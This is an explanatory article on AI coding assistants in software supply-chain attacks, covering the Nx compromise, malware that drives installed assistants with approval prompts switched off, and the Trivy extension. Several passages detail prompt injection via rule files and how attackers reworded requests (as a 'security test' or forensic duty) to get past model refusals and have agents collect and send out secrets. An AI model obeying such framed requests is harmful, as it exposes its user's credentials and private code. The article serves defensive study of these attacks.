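# AI coding assistants as targets and instruments of software supply-chain attacks

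## What is a software supply-chain attack, and where do AI coding assistants come into it?

A software supply-chain attack is a cyberattack that reaches victims through software they already trust, such as a reusable package, an editor extension or the system that builds a program. The attacker changes one component, and the change reaches everyone who depends on it through ordinary installs and updates. Since 2025, many such attacks have involved AI coding assistants, which are AI tools that help write software, from autocomplete to programs that work on their own. A coding agent is an assistant that can edit files, run commands and install software.

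Most programs consist largely of other people's code. A developer who needs a common function downloads a package from a package registry, a public store such as npm for JavaScript or PyPI for Python. A package that a program needs in order to build or run is called a dependency. Dependencies have their own dependencies, so installing one package can bring in dozens of others whose names the developer has never read. Anyone who gains control of one of these packages can put code on the developer's machine.

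GitHub, which runs npm and the largest code-hosting service, describes a common sequence in recent attacks. The attacker compromises one project, searches it for credentials, and uses them to publish malware through other projects, where the attacker searches for more credentials.

### The path of a package

A small JavaScript library that formats dates might have its source code in a GitHub repository, and its maintainer edits the code on a laptop. The earliest points an attacker can compromise are the laptop and the maintainer's accounts, often through phishing. Since June 2026 npm has switched high-impact accounts to read-only for 72 hours after someone changes the email address or uses a recovery code, which gives the real owner time to react.

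Strangers can also contribute by copying the repository (the copy is called a fork), changing the copy and opening a pull request, which is a request for the maintainer to merge the change. The maintainer may miss a malicious change during review. A pull request can also do damage before anyone reads it, because opening it can trigger the project's build pipeline (often called CI/CD), the automated system that tests, builds and publishes the code.

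GitHub's version of this system, GitHub Actions, runs automated jobs called workflows in response to events such as pull requests. *Unpacking Security Scanners for GitHub Actions Workflows* (Fares, Gamage and Baudry, 2026) describes how these jobs run. GitHub sends the job to a runner, usually a fresh virtual machine, along with a temporary access token for the repository and any secrets the job needs. The runner copies the code, fetches the dependencies and executes the listed steps. Many steps call an "action", a ready-made component that often comes from someone else's repository.

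Each of these parts gives an attacker an opening. If a workflow pastes the title of a pull request into a command line, a stranger can write a title that the runner executes as a command. If the job's token has broad permissions, a single hijacked step can rewrite the repository. Actions are also dependencies. In March 2025 an attacker tampered with a popular one, tj-actions/changed-files, and compromised tens of thousands of workflows. The victims had referred to the action by a version label, which anyone who controls the action can move to different code. Referring to it by the hash of an exact commit prevents this, but the security company Datadog found that 71% of organisations never do so for any action (*The case for GitHub Actions security after recent supply chain attacks*, 2026). Attackers could also use the cache, a store of files that workflows share to save time. Until GitHub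 made the cache read-only for untrusted triggers in June 2026, a job with few privileges could leave a poisoned file there for the release job to pick up.

When the new version of the date library is ready, the pipeline sends it to npm. Traditionally, the pipeline authenticates with a publishing token, a secret that lets anyone who holds it release new versions. Such tokens can leak into logs or configuration files, and a thief can use one until somebody revokes it. The alternative is trusted publishing, which npm's *Trusted publishers* explains. The maintainer names one repository and one workflow file, and the registry accepts releases from that workflow using a short-lived credential created for each release. This leaves no long-lived publishing token to steal, but it does not help if the attacker controls the named workflow. For that case, npm added an optional setting in May 2026 called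 staged publishing, which keeps a new version unpublished until a person approves it with a second authentication factor.

A package that arrives by trusted publishing from a public repository also carries a provenance attestation, a signed record of which repository and pipeline produced it. GitHub introduced these records to npm in 2023 because a registry page could show what a package contained but not where it came from (*Introducing npm package provenance*, 2023). The record shows the build environment, the source commit, the workflow file and an entry in a public log, according to npm's *Viewing package provenance*. It proves only where the package came from, and OpenSSF's *Build Provenance for All Package Registries*, guidance from an industry foundation for open-source security, warns that provenance does not make a package secure or trustworthy. If an attacker slips code into the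 repository or hijacks the real pipeline, the malicious release still gets a genuine attestation.

The last stage is another developer's machine or another project's pipeline. The main danger here has been the install script, which is code that runs automatically when a package is installed. Package authors use install scripts for legitimate work such as compiling components for the user's computer. Attackers like them because the malware runs on installation, even if the developer never uses the package. Until version 12, released in July 2026, npm ran the install scripts of every dependency by default. It now runs only those that the project has explicitly allowed (GitHub, *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation*, 2026). The same rule applies to packages that list no install script but contain a certain build file, which previously caused npm to start a compilation (GitHub,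 *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12*, 2026). Malicious code in the body of a package still runs when a program loads the package.

### The pull_request_target trigger

The GitHub feature pull_request_target recurs in these attacks, including the August 2025 break-in at Nx, a widely used build tool. It runs a job with the project's own permissions when an outsider proposes a change.

The ordinary trigger, pull_request, instead takes the workflow file from the proposed change, so a stranger may have written the instructions that the runner executes. GitHub therefore gives the job a read-only token and withholds the project's other secrets. Those limits interfere with some useful tasks, such as labelling proposals or posting test results. GitHub created pull_request_target for these tasks. It takes both the workflow file and, unless configured otherwise, the code from the project's default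 branch. Because only code that the maintainers have accepted runs, GitHub can safely supply the secrets and a token that can write to the repository.

The arrangement fails when a maintainer overrides the default. GitHub's *Securely using pull_request_target* describes the usual mistake. A maintainer who needs a secret to test outside contributions switches to pull_request_target and tells the job to fetch the contributor's code. Fetching the code is harmless in itself, but the next step builds or tests it. That step runs whatever the contributor put in the build file, the test command or the list of dependencies, with access to the project's secrets. Security researchers call this a "pwn request". The attacker only has to open a pull request, and nobody has to approve it.

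It is hard to say how many projects are exposed. *GitHub Actions security in Python packages* (2026) counted 7,025 repositories behind PyPI packages with workflows that a scanner flagged for dangerous triggers. That is an upper bound, since the scanner does not check for protections in a repository's settings, only the workflow file. Datadog reported that 38% of organisations had at least one workflow open to dangerous triggers or to command injection through text such as titles. Datadog sells a product that detects these faults, and its figure counts organisations, many of which have many workflows.

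GitHub has restricted the pull_request_target trigger in stages. Since December 2025, it has always taken the workflow from the default branch, so an attacker can no longer target an old branch that still holds a vulnerable copy (GitHub, *Actions pull_request_target and environment branch protections changes*, 2025). In June 2026, the standard component for fetching code began blocking outsiders' code in these privileged jobs. GitHub (2026) listed the remaining gaps: a workflow can fetch the same code with other commands, other triggers such as a comment on an issue can start a privileged job, and maintainers can switch the protection off. GitHub set December 2, 2026 as the date for blocking pull_request_target by default in all public repositories, except where a project's policy explicitly allows it (GitHub, *pull_request_target blocked by default December 2*, 2026).

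### From autocomplete to agents

Early coding assistants were not among these entry points, because they only suggested text. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 142 studies, traces how this changed. Around 2018 TabNine, and later GitHub Copilot, began to suggest whole functions. From late 2022, ChatGPT let people ask for code in plain language. Editors such as Cursor then let the model read the whole project, and agents such as Devin and Claude Code could act on it. In November 2024 the Model Context Protocol gave agents a common way to connect to outside tools and data.

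Jha and colleagues sort the uses of these tools into six levels, according to what the software may do without permission:

| Level | What the assistant does | What the human approves |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Completes the line being written | Every suggestion |
| L1 | Writes fragments on request | Each fragment before it goes into the project |
| L2 | Proposes edits across several files | Each set of changes |
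| L3 | Runs commands, tests and package installations | Single commands or risky steps |
| L4 | Plans, writes, tests and submits a change | The finished result |
| L5 | Starts maintenance work on its own | The policy that governs it, and exceptions |

The important levels for security are L3 and L4. At L3, the assistant executes actions instead of proposing them, so a mistake can damage the developer's machine or a build server. At L4, a flaw can reach shared systems before any human has looked at it. The levels describe how an assistant is used, so the same agent may be at L2 in one project and at L4 when it works unattended in the cloud.

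Many developers now use coding agents every day. *AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey of more than 15,000 professional developers by the toolmaker JetBrains, found that 90% used agents at work at least weekly and 68% daily between May and July 2026. Claude Code was the most used, by 39% of developers, followed by GitHub Copilot at 21% and OpenAI's Codex at 16%. *Agents on a leash* (2026), which reports an April poll by the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow, found lower daily use at work. In that poll, 37% of all respondents and 40% of developers used AI agents daily, and the overall figure was up from 14% in 2025. The samples and questions differ, and use was growing fast between the two surveys, so the true level of daily use is uncertain. Both figures are high enough that an attacker who reaches a developer's machine has a good chance of finding an agent there.

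### Approval prompts and prompt injection

A coding agent normally runs under its user's account, so it can open whatever the user can, including login keys, cloud credentials and publishing tokens. The usual safeguard is the approval prompt, a request for the user's permission before the agent takes a risky action. An agent that stops at every command saves little time, so vendors let users approve some commands in advance or turn on automatic approval for all of them, and developers have good reason to use these settings.

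Even with the prompts on, the protection is incomplete. *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (Liu, Zhao et al., 2026) collects flaws that let attackers act before the first prompt appeared or get the agent to turn on automatic approval. In versions of Cursor before 2.3, some commands ran without approval even when the user's list of permitted commands was empty. If the terminal is blocked, a manipulated assistant can still write the harmful command into the source code, which the developer then runs as part of normal work.

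An agent usually attempts such things because of prompt injection, in which an AI reads text in some material and follows it as an instruction. The text might be in a project's documentation, a bug report, a code comment or a package description. Conventional programs can use fixed rules to separate commands from data, but a language model receives its user's request, the project's files and the output of its tools as one sequence of tokens (the fragments of text it processes). Nothing in that sequence enforces a boundary between what the user wants and what a stranger wrote.

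Training a model to ignore stray instructions helps, and so do filters that look for them, but both depend on judging what a passage of text is for. Jha and colleagues point out that the purpose of text in software projects is often ambiguous. Documentation is full of legitimate instructions, such as installation commands, and an agent that ignored all of them would be useless. The other approach is to isolate untrusted material from the part of the system that plans actions, so that a successful injection can do less. Researchers have tested this mostly on general office-style tasks, and much less on code repositories, where instructions and data are mixed throughout.

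Liu and colleagues measured the problem in mid-2025 versions of Cursor and GitHub Copilot. They placed 314 malicious instructions in rule files, which developers download to tell an assistant how to write code for a project, then gave the assistant a normal task and recorded the commands it ran. Between 41% and 84% of the attacks succeeded, depending on the set-up. These figures are probably a poor guide to the newest models, although the cause that Liu and colleagues identify, the single stream of tokens, remains. The test also favoured the attacker, because an assistant is supposed to obey a rule file, and the same text in a bug report might have had less effect.

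### Four roles for the assistant

AI coding assistants have entered supply-chain attacks in four roles, which differ in what the attacker controls.

In one, an attacker tampers with the assistant itself. An assistant is software, with a repository, a build pipeline and a place in an extension store, so everything said above about the date library applies to it. In July 2025 an attacker got a destructive prompt into a release of Amazon Q, Amazon's coding assistant, and Amazon delivered it through its own update channel.

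Malware can use an assistant that has not been tampered with. Malicious code already running on the victim's machine, perhaps from an install script, calls the assistant it finds there to search for secrets, as the Nx malware did. This appeals to attackers because an agent can adapt to an unfamiliar environment. In tests by Liu and colleagues, an assistant given an injected instruction to find cloud credentials first scanned the entire disk, then narrowed the search to the user's home directory because the full scan was inefficient. It had no script for either step.

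An attacker can also trick the assistant into carrying out the attack. The attacker then has no code on the machine and only supplies text, in a public comment or a downloaded project, with instructions that the assistant follows. This is called prompt injection, and it is especially dangerous inside a build pipeline. An agent that answers strangers' bug reports while it holds the project's credentials repeats the mistake behind the pwn request, except that the attacker's instructions are in plain language instead of a build file.

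Finally, the assistant can make mistakes that attackers can later exploit. It may write a workflow with an unsafe trigger, or recommend a package that does not exist. An attacker can then register that package's name, a practice called slopsquatting.

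## How were the Nx packages compromised, and what was stolen?

In August 2025 an attacker exploited an unsafe workflow to steal the npm publishing token for Nx, a build tool for JavaScript projects with about six million installs a week. The attacker then released malicious versions of Nx that collected credentials from developers' machines and posted them publicly on GitHub. The Nx team described the break-in in a security advisory and a post-mortem. The advisory, which includes a minute-by-minute timeline, is available in full in OSV's *Malicious code in nx (npm)* (2025), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities. The post-mortem is Strumpflohner's *S1ngularity* (2025).

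### From a pull request title to an npm token

On August 21, the Nx team merged a workflow that checked whether pull request titles followed the project's format. The workflow pasted each title into a shell script, so any outsider could run commands by putting them in a title. Because the workflow used the pull_request_target trigger, those commands would run with the project's own permissions.

The workflow had no access to the npm token, and the team at first did not see how anyone could use the workflow to reach a secret. But GitHub gave the job a temporary repository token with both read and write access, which was GitHub's original default. In February 2023, GitHub made read-only the default for new repositories, but Nx's repository was older.

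Branch protection rules prevented the repository token from changing Nx's main branch directly, but the attacker used it to start the workflow that published Nx. Maintainers triggered this workflow manually to release test versions. Anyone with a suitable token could also start it remotely through GitHub's API and choose which branch it ran on. The workflow checked that it was running in a repository owned by Nx's company, but a new branch inside the real repository passed that check.

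Workflows on that branch could access the npm token because Nx had stored it as a repository secret, which GitHub makes available to workflows on every branch (Houwing, 2025, *GitHub Actions learnings from the recent nx hack*). GitHub also offers environment secrets, which a project can restrict to certain branches or release only after a person approves.

At 4:50 p.m. on August 24, the attacker made a commit that would send the npm token to an outside web address. At 5:04 the attacker opened a pull request with commands in its title. Those commands obtained the repository token, created a branch with a malicious script in place of the real one, and started the publishing workflow on that branch. By 5:11 the attacker had deleted the record of the run. The workflow published no packages that day, and the team learned of these events only three days later, from GitHub's audit logs.

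### Why removing the workflow did not close the hole

The Nx team had already tried to fix the flaw. About six hours after the merge, a post on X warned that outsiders could exploit the workflow. The team saw the post the next afternoon and removed the workflow from the main branch within half an hour. Seven minutes later, the team turned on CodeQL, GitHub's code scanner. It reported no critical vulnerabilities, but the flawed file was no longer on the main branch by then.

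Copies of the flawed workflow file remained on other branches. At the time, pull_request_target took the workflow from the branch that the pull request proposed to change, which the person opening the pull request chose. The team believes the attacker picked an outdated branch with the flawed file. On August 27, the team reproduced the attack this way and then updated the outdated branches.

After the attack, GitHub Security Lab (2025), GitHub's vulnerability research team, reported that the flawed workflow remained on two more branches, one for the 21.4 releases and one for the website. An attacker could still have run code through these branches, but by then Nx required a second authentication factor for publishing, which limited the possible damage.

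GitHub's December 2025 change to the trigger closed this route, but incomplete fixes are still common. In *Missing Security-Fix Backporting for GitHub Actions Workflows*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026) examined 24,238 projects that had fixed a workflow weakness on the default branch, then checked 474,490 of the projects' release branches for the same weakness. They found it on 47.3% of those branches, and on 74% of the branches that contained the workflow.

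Most of those leftover problems differ from the one at Nx. Where maintainers had fixed a dangerous trigger on the default branch, 33% of the release branches with that workflow still had the problem. For actions not pinned to an exact commit, the figure was 92%. The scanner also flags weaknesses that may not be exploitable, so the figures are better evidence of how often maintainers overlook old branches than of how many projects an outsider could break into.

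### Evidence that an AI wrote the workflow

Houwing quotes the line "Generated with Claude Code", which was attached to the change that introduced the workflow and names Anthropic's coding agent. The security company Snyk, in its analysis *Weaponizing AI Coding Agents for Malware in the Nx Malicious Package* (2025), more cautiously describes the code as "estimated" to have come from Claude Code. The Nx team linked to the change in its advisory but did not say there or in the post-mortem whether AI helped write the workflow.

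The line is good evidence that Claude Code wrote at least part of the change, but it does not show what the developer asked for, whether the dangerous trigger came from the developer or the model, or how much a person edited the result.

Reviewers also had a chance to catch the mistake, since Strumpflohner says every pull request at Nx needs explicit approval from one or more designated code owners. GitHub's documentation warned about the trigger. Houwing concludes that none of the people involved recognised the danger, and notes that the project had no tool to scan its workflows. GitHub's scanner, which is free for public repositories, would have detected the command injection.

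The attack also depended on more than the AI-written file. The flawed workflow would have been much less useful to the attacker if the repository token had been read-only, or if only the main branch had been able to use the npm token. The incident shows that a coding assistant can produce an unsafe workflow and that ordinary review can miss it, but not whether a developer working without an assistant would have done better.

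### The malicious releases

The attacker waited two days before using the npm token. The first malicious versions appeared at 6:32 p.m. on August 26, and within about two hours the attacker had published eight of the main Nx package and others of several related packages. A user reported the problem on GitHub at 8:30, but the Nx team didn't notice until 9:58. npm removed the main packages at 10:44, a little over four hours after the first malicious release.

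Some accounts give a longer period. Kurmi (2025), in *s1ngularity*, says the attack lasted about five hours and 20 minutes, until Nx revoked the compromised access. Two smaller packages, @nx/key and @nx/enterprise-cloud, stayed on npm until 6:20 the next morning, almost 12 hours after the attacker published them.

Each infected package had an install script that stopped immediately on Windows but ran on macOS and Linux. It collected GitHub and npm tokens, along with the machine's environment variables, which often contain passwords and access keys. It also prompted any AI coding assistants it found to search for other sensitive files. Then it used the victim's GitHub token to create a public repository in the victim's account, with a name beginning "s1ngularity-repository", and uploaded the collected data there. The data was encoded but not encrypted, so anyone who found the repository could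 read it.

*s1ngularity's Aftermath*, an analysis by the cloud security company Wiz, suggests that the attacker used GitHub this way to avoid setting up servers that might reveal their identity. The malware also added a shutdown command to files that run whenever the user opens a terminal. The terminal would then ask for the user's password, and entering it would turn the computer off.

Some victims did not use Nx in any of their projects. They had Nx Console, an extension for the code editor VS Code, which checked the current version of Nx by installing the latest package. Just opening the editor that evening could therefore run the malware. The Nx team learned of this at 3:33 a.m. on August 27 and five hours later released a version of the extension without the check.

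### The damage in three phases

Wiz divides the damage into three phases. GitGuardian (2025), a company that searches public code for leaked secrets, published separate counts for the first two.

| Phase | What happened | Wiz | GitGuardian |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 26–27 | The malware posted victims' secrets on GitHub | Over 1,700 users; over 2,000 distinct secrets | 1,346 repositories, of which 1,079 contained secrets; 2,349 distinct secrets |
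| From August 28 | Attackers used stolen GitHub tokens to make private repositories public | At least 480 accounts; over 6,700 repositories | 10,767 repositories; 82,901 secrets |
| From August 31 | Two compromised users' accounts published one organisation's code | Over 500 repositories | No count |

GitGuardian's first-phase count is smaller than Wiz's, probably because GitGuardian counted earlier. It took its count on August 27, while new repositories were still appearing, and later reported more than 1,400. Wiz published its figure after the third phase had begun. The units also differ, since Wiz counted people and GitGuardian counted repositories. That difference alone would make GitGuardian's number larger, because some victims ran the malware more than once and ended up with several repositories.

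Both counts leave out people who ran the malware on machines where it found no working GitHub token. It needed a token to publish the data it had gathered, so that data stayed on the victim's machine. Nobody knows how many people were left out.

The second phase was more serious for companies, because a developer's GitHub token often gives access to an employer's private code. About two-thirds of the 480 accounts Wiz identified belonged to organisations, one of which had more than 700 repositories exposed. The attackers renamed the repositories before making them public. GitGuardian found secrets in 2,399 of the repositories it counted, and 11,168 of those secrets still worked.

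Neither company explains why GitGuardian's total for this phase is so much higher than Wiz's, which Wiz presents as a minimum. GitGuardian monitors GitHub's public record of events, which shows each time a private repository becomes public, so it could count repositories that disappeared soon afterwards. Its total may be more complete, but the available figures are not enough to confirm this.

### How long the stolen tokens worked

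GitHub began hiding the repositories containing the stolen secrets at about 5 a.m. on August 27, ten and a half hours after the first malicious release. Hiding them did not disable the credentials inside, which other people might already have copied. Wiz tested the leaked GitHub tokens and found that almost 90% still worked on the morning of August 28, the day the attack's second phase began, and almost 80% on the evening of August 29.

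GitHub then revoked the tokens in bulk, and by the evening of August 30 only about 5% remained valid. The leaked npm tokens lasted longer. More than 40% of them, almost 100 in all, still worked when Wiz published its analysis. An attacker could have used any of these to publish malware in another project's name.

The delay occurred partly because many organisations did not know they were affected. The malware created its repositories in developers' personal accounts, where an employer's security team would not normally look. The Nx team left warnings in those repositories, but these often did not reach the employer. Wiz contacted more than 50 major organisations directly, and the vast majority said they had not known the attack affected them.

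### The UNC6426 cloud takeover

One stolen token led to the destruction of a company's production systems. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, investigated the attack. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* (2026) describes it without naming the company. Google calls the attacker UNC6426.

An employee of the victim company opened a code editor with the Nx Console extension, which installed the malicious Nx package. The package stole the employee's GitHub token and posted it publicly. Later that day, someone used the token to enter the company's GitHub account. Two days after the infection, UNC6426 began searching the account with a tool that extracts secrets from build pipelines, and obtained the credentials of a service account, which software uses instead of a person.

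UNC6426 then moved into the company's cloud system at Amazon Web Services (AWS). AWS was configured to trust the company's build pipeline and issue it temporary credentials, so the pipeline did not store an AWS password. Trusted publishing on npm is based on the same technology. Because UNC6426 controlled the service account, it could request these credentials too. They belonged to a role with far more permissions than it needed, including permission to create other roles. Less than 72 hours after the theft of the first token, UNC6426 used that role to create a new one with full administrator rights.

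The attacker then copied files from the company's cloud storage, shut down production servers and databases, and decrypted application keys. The attacker also renamed all of the company's internal GitHub repositories and made them public. The company detected the intrusion three days after the infection and quickly removed the attacker's access. The company used short-lived credentials, so there was no AWS password to steal, but a role with excessive permissions still allowed the attacker to do this damage.

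The new repository names followed the pattern of the second phase, which suggests that the same people may have been involved. Google Cloud does not make that connection, and attributes the original compromise of Nx to an unknown group. It dates the tampering with the package to August 24, but in Nx's timeline the attacker stole the npm token that day and the malicious versions followed on August 26.

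### What Nx changed

Strumpflohner calls it a critical mistake that anyone who gained access to the Nx repository could publish to npm. Before the attack, maintainers needed a second authentication factor to log in to their accounts but not to publish. By noon on August 27, the team had moved all its packages to trusted publishing and stopped using npm tokens. Because trusted publishing does not stop an attacker who controls the publishing workflow, the team also required a person to approve every release with a second factor.

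The team also replaced the other secrets stored in the repository. A maintainer must now approve workflows started by any outside contributor, including people who have contributed before. Under this rule, the malicious pull request of August 24 would have needed a maintainer's approval before its workflows could run.

Provenance attestations helped the team investigate, but they did not protect users. Recent genuine versions of Nx had attestations and the malicious versions did not, so the team knew that the releases had not come from its own pipeline and knew to look for a stolen token. npm installed the malicious versions anyway because it did not require an attestation. Nx and Nx Console now check for one before running the latest version of Nx.

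## How did malware use the assistants already on victims' machines, and did it work?

The malicious Nx packages of August 2025 stole tokens with ordinary code, and also started any AI coding assistants they found and told them to search the victim's disk. Kurmi called this the first documented case of malware using assistants this way. The search usually failed. In the sample Wiz examined, it yielded files from under a quarter of victims and fewer than 100 working secrets, while the attack as a whole exposed more than 2,000. A second attack, in February 2026, relied much more heavily on assistants and has no confirmed victims.

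### How the malware started an assistant

The malware used command-line assistants, which run in a terminal. Any program running under a developer's account can start one. According to Snyk's analysis of the code, the install script checked whether the computer had Claude Code, Google's Gemini CLI or Amazon Q. It started each one it found with an option that turns off approval prompts, and passed it a written request to look for certain kinds of files and save a list of their locations.

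The install script did the rest without the assistant. It read the list, opened each file on it and added the contents to the data it would upload. Docker, which makes software for isolating programs from each other, points out that none of this required an exploit, because the assistant was already installed, logged in and able to read the developer's home directory.

The malware started the assistant itself, so this was not quite prompt injection. The request arrived as if the user had typed it, so a model's training to distrust instructions in documents did not apply. With the approval prompts off, the only remaining safeguards were that the model might refuse a request that looked harmful and that the tool might limit which folders the model could open.

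### Reasons and costs for the attacker

Wiz says the main attractions of using an assistant are flexibility and novelty. Security software often looks for code that resembles known malware, and a request in English for a list of files doesn't resemble it. An assistant can also adapt to the machine. In *Analysing the AI used in the Nx Attack*, McCarty (2025) ran the malware's requests on a Mac. Gemini's first search command failed because it used options that macOS does not support, so Gemini rewrote the command and finished the search. In an interview for Okta's *The s1ngularity attack* (2025), McCarty compared the method to "living off the land", the practice of attacking a computer with trusted programs already on it.

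Malware may also use an assistant to gain the assistant's privileges. This advantage was small in the Nx attack, because the install script ran under the same user account as the assistant and could already read the same files. The assistant mainly provided a disguise, since a coding tool that reads many files looks normal. An assistant's privileges matter more when it has its own connections, for example to the user's email or chat service.

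The main drawback of using a victim's own assistant is unreliability. The method needs a working assistant on the machine and a model that complies with the request, and the same request can succeed on one run and fail on the next. Assistants also leave prompt logs on the computers where they run. Cisco Talos, a security research group, has collected many of these logs from tools such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. Investigators could use such a log from a victim's machine to see exactly what the malware requested.

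Malware could contact a model over the internet instead of relying on the victim's assistant, but it would need an account or key that the model's provider could trace and shut off.

### How the request changed during the attack

The attacker rewrote the request several times in about two hours. Wiz describes at least three payloads, which match the three names the malware gave its repositories. McCarty, who compared 11 of the 19 malicious releases, found four versions of the request. The counts differ because Wiz groups Nx 21.7.0 with an earlier release, while McCarty found that its wording was different.

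McCarty ran each version with approval prompts turned off and estimated how often it worked:

| First release (US Eastern time) | What the request sought | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6:32 p.m. | Cryptocurrency wallets, login keys and files of secrets, in named folders | 0% | 100% |
| 7:54 p.m. | Almost any text file, presented as an authorised security test | 100% | 50% |
| 8:17 p.m. | Configuration and other text files, presented as a simple file search | 20% | 0% |
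| 8:37 p.m. | Configuration files and logs, leaving out source code | 50% | 50% |

These rates are rough because they come from a few runs each on one computer. The 20% rate is two successes in ten attempts. For the last version, McCarty describes Gemini creating the list in two of five runs but reports the rate as 50%, although two of five is 40%.

The first version of the prompt openly described what a thief would want, and Claude refused it every time. Later versions made the task look harmless by telling the assistant to list files without copying or changing them. The assistant could follow these instructions completely and still help the attacker, because the install script copied the files afterwards, a step the model had no way to detect.

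A vaguer request also produced a less useful list. Claude listed 181,071 files in response to the supposed security test. McCarty describes them as files with potential credentials, but the request also covered licences and documentation, so most of them probably contained nothing secret.

Wiz found that the phrase "penetration testing", the usual term for an authorised break-in, led models to refuse the security-test prompt, but Claude accepted that prompt every time in McCarty's tests. Victims had different versions of the tools and different settings, so Wiz's observations are the better guide to what happened in the attack. McCarty's tests are more useful for showing how much a change of wording can affect a model's response.

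McCarty concludes that the attacker was testing the requests on real victims, and the timing supports this. The third version, which failed almost completely with both tools, appeared 23 minutes after the second, and the attacker replaced it 20 minutes later.

### How often the search succeeded

Wiz obtained data on more than 1,000 of the at least 1,700 users whose secrets the malware published. About half of the victims had at least one of the three assistants. Most of these had Claude Code, while roughly 15% had Gemini and 5% had Amazon Q.

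Some of the installed assistants did not run properly because, for example, the user's account had run out of credit or the login details did not work. On some machines, Claude Code's option for skipping approvals needed the user's approval.

Other searches failed after the assistant had started:

- Claude refused almost a quarter of the time. Amazon Q, which uses Claude models, behaved similarly, and Gemini refused less often.
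- Almost a quarter of Gemini runs failed because the tool, by default, limits the model to the folder it is working in.
- In many other runs, across all three tools, the assistant searched only the folder of the Nx package. The malware then uploaded 14 or 15 harmless files that belonged to Nx.

The malware uploaded files found by an AI search in 250 cases, involving 225 users. The uploads contained more than 20,000 files but fewer than 100 distinct working secrets, most of them keys for AI services and cloud platforms. Wiz saw no successful theft of cryptocurrency data, although the first request had focused on it.

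GitGuardian found an assistant on 33% of the compromised systems. The malware tried to use one on 366 systems, and the assistant wrote the list on 95 of these, or 26%. Wiz's figures imply a higher rate. If half of its sample had an assistant and 225 users lost files, the search produced something for a little under half of those who had one. GitGuardian published its figures on August 28, earlier than Wiz, and may have had less complete data, but neither company explains the gap. By either company's count, the search produced nothing for most victims.

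GitGuardian attributes many of the failures to model refusals, and suggests that refusals may be a valuable, if unintended, security control. Wiz's breakdown suggests that refusals played a smaller role. If models refused about a quarter of the time, refusals account for only about a third of the failures GitGuardian counted. Faulty configurations, folder limits and poor searches probably stopped more attempts.

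### The AI search's share of the stolen secrets

The AI search accounted for less than 5% of the secrets (fewer than 100 out of more than 2,000). This is only a rough estimate, because the first number comes from Wiz's sample and the second from the whole first phase of the attack. Scaling up the sample to all 1,700 users would give at most about 170 secrets, or 8.5%.

Wiz's count of 170 secrets from the AI search includes only those that still worked, so it should be compared with the leaked secrets that GitGuardian found were still valid. There were just over 1,100 of these, about half of all the leaked secrets GitGuardian had identified. That puts the AI search's share of working secrets at about 15%, which is probably near the upper limit.

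These counts also leave out victims without a working GitHub token, and assistants may have been more or less common among them. Wiz considers its sample representative of the victims but does not say how it tested this. Some of the secrets in the files may also have been in the environment variables that the ordinary code had already taken, so the AI search may have added even less.

The AI search probably accounted for an even smaller share of the damage. In the second phase, the attackers exposed thousands of private repositories using GitHub tokens that the ordinary code had collected. The secrets from the AI search had some value, since one working cloud key can do serious harm, but the worst known consequences of the Nx attack did not depend on them.

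The attacker could have done the search without AI. The first request already listed the folders to search and the file names to look for, and a short script could have used the same list with no risk of refusal. McCarty concludes that using AI limited the attack. Okta's article argues that agents are unpredictable but reliable enough at scale, which is also reasonable. Each extra attempt cost the attacker almost nothing because the victims' own accounts paid for the model, and 225 people lost files. Even so, the Nx attack would have succeeded without the AI search.

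### The Trivy extension

In February 2026, an attacker who had broken into the repository of Trivy, a security scanner made by Aqua Security, used a stolen publishing token to release two malicious versions of Trivy's VS Code extension. They appeared on Open VSX, an extension store separate from Microsoft's. *Trivy wiped out after a supply chain attack by an AI bot* (Robert, 2026) reports that version 1.8.12 came out on February 27 and version 1.8.13 the next day, and that users could download them for about 34 hours in total. OSV's *MAL-2026-2230* (2026) lists all earlier versions on Open VSX as safe.

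According to *Hackerbot-Claw*, Cohen's (2026) analysis for the AI security company Pillar Security, the extension tried to start five assistants whenever a developer opened a project, skipping any that were not installed. It ran them in the background, with no visible output and with their permission checks relaxed. It also gave Claude Code access to the entire disk, which could have avoided the folder limits that stopped some of the Nx searches.

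The biggest change from Nx was in how much the attacker left to the assistant:

| | Nx packages | Trivy extension |
|---|---|---|
| What triggered the malware | Installing the package | Opening a project in the editor |
| Assistants | Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Amazon Q | Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot CLI, Kiro CLI |
| The assistant's task | List the locations of files | Find sensitive data, collect it and send it out |
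| The ordinary code's task | Steal tokens, read the listed files and upload everything | Start the assistants |
| If every assistant refused | The attacker still got the tokens | The attacker got nothing |

The Trivy design left very little suspicious code for a scanner to find, but it made the attacker entirely dependent on the assistants' cooperation and judgement.

The request in version 1.8.12 was about 2,000 words long. It presented the assistant as a forensic investigator with a legal duty to report wrongdoing, and instructed it to send its findings through every channel it could find, including email and Slack. The shorter request in version 1.8.13 instructed the assistant to write a report on the machine's tools, login sessions and tokens, and to put the report in a new repository in the victim's GitHub account.

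The security company Socket, quoted by The Hacker News (2026), said both designs had serious flaws. The first request could scatter the data through many channels without giving the attacker a reliable way to collect it. The second was vague enough that the assistant might create a private repository, which the attacker could not see. Version 1.8.13 also required the victim to have GitHub's command-line tool installed and logged in.

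The Nx malware turned off approval prompts, which removed the user's chance to object, but Claude still refused almost a quarter of the time. This contradicts, as a general rule, Cohen's argument that coding agents in permissive modes carry out tasks without judging whether a claim of authority is legitimate.

### The search for Trivy victims

Nobody has confirmed that the extension stole data from anyone. In Socket's report on the incident, *Unauthorized AI Agent Execution Code Published to OpenVSX*, Van der Zee and Burckhardt found no public repositories containing stolen data. Robert also found none and notes that nobody had published the number of installations. *AI Agent Backdoors Trivy Security Scanner, Weaponizes a VS Code Extension*, by grith, a company that sells protection for coding agents, likewise reports no evidence that either version succeeded.

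This evidence is weaker than it looks. A search for public repositories would miss private ones and reveal nothing about version 1.8.12, which did not use that method. An assistant following the earlier request might have emailed a victim's credentials to a colleague or posted them in a company chat. The data would have leaked without reaching the attacker, and outside researchers would probably not have known.

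GitHub nevertheless gave the incident the highest possible severity score, 10.0, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-28353 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database. The score reflects how much harm the malicious code could do and how easily, not how many people it harmed. According to the entry, nobody had identified affected releases other than version 1.8.12, although Socket's analysis covers both versions.

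### Would stronger agents change the result?

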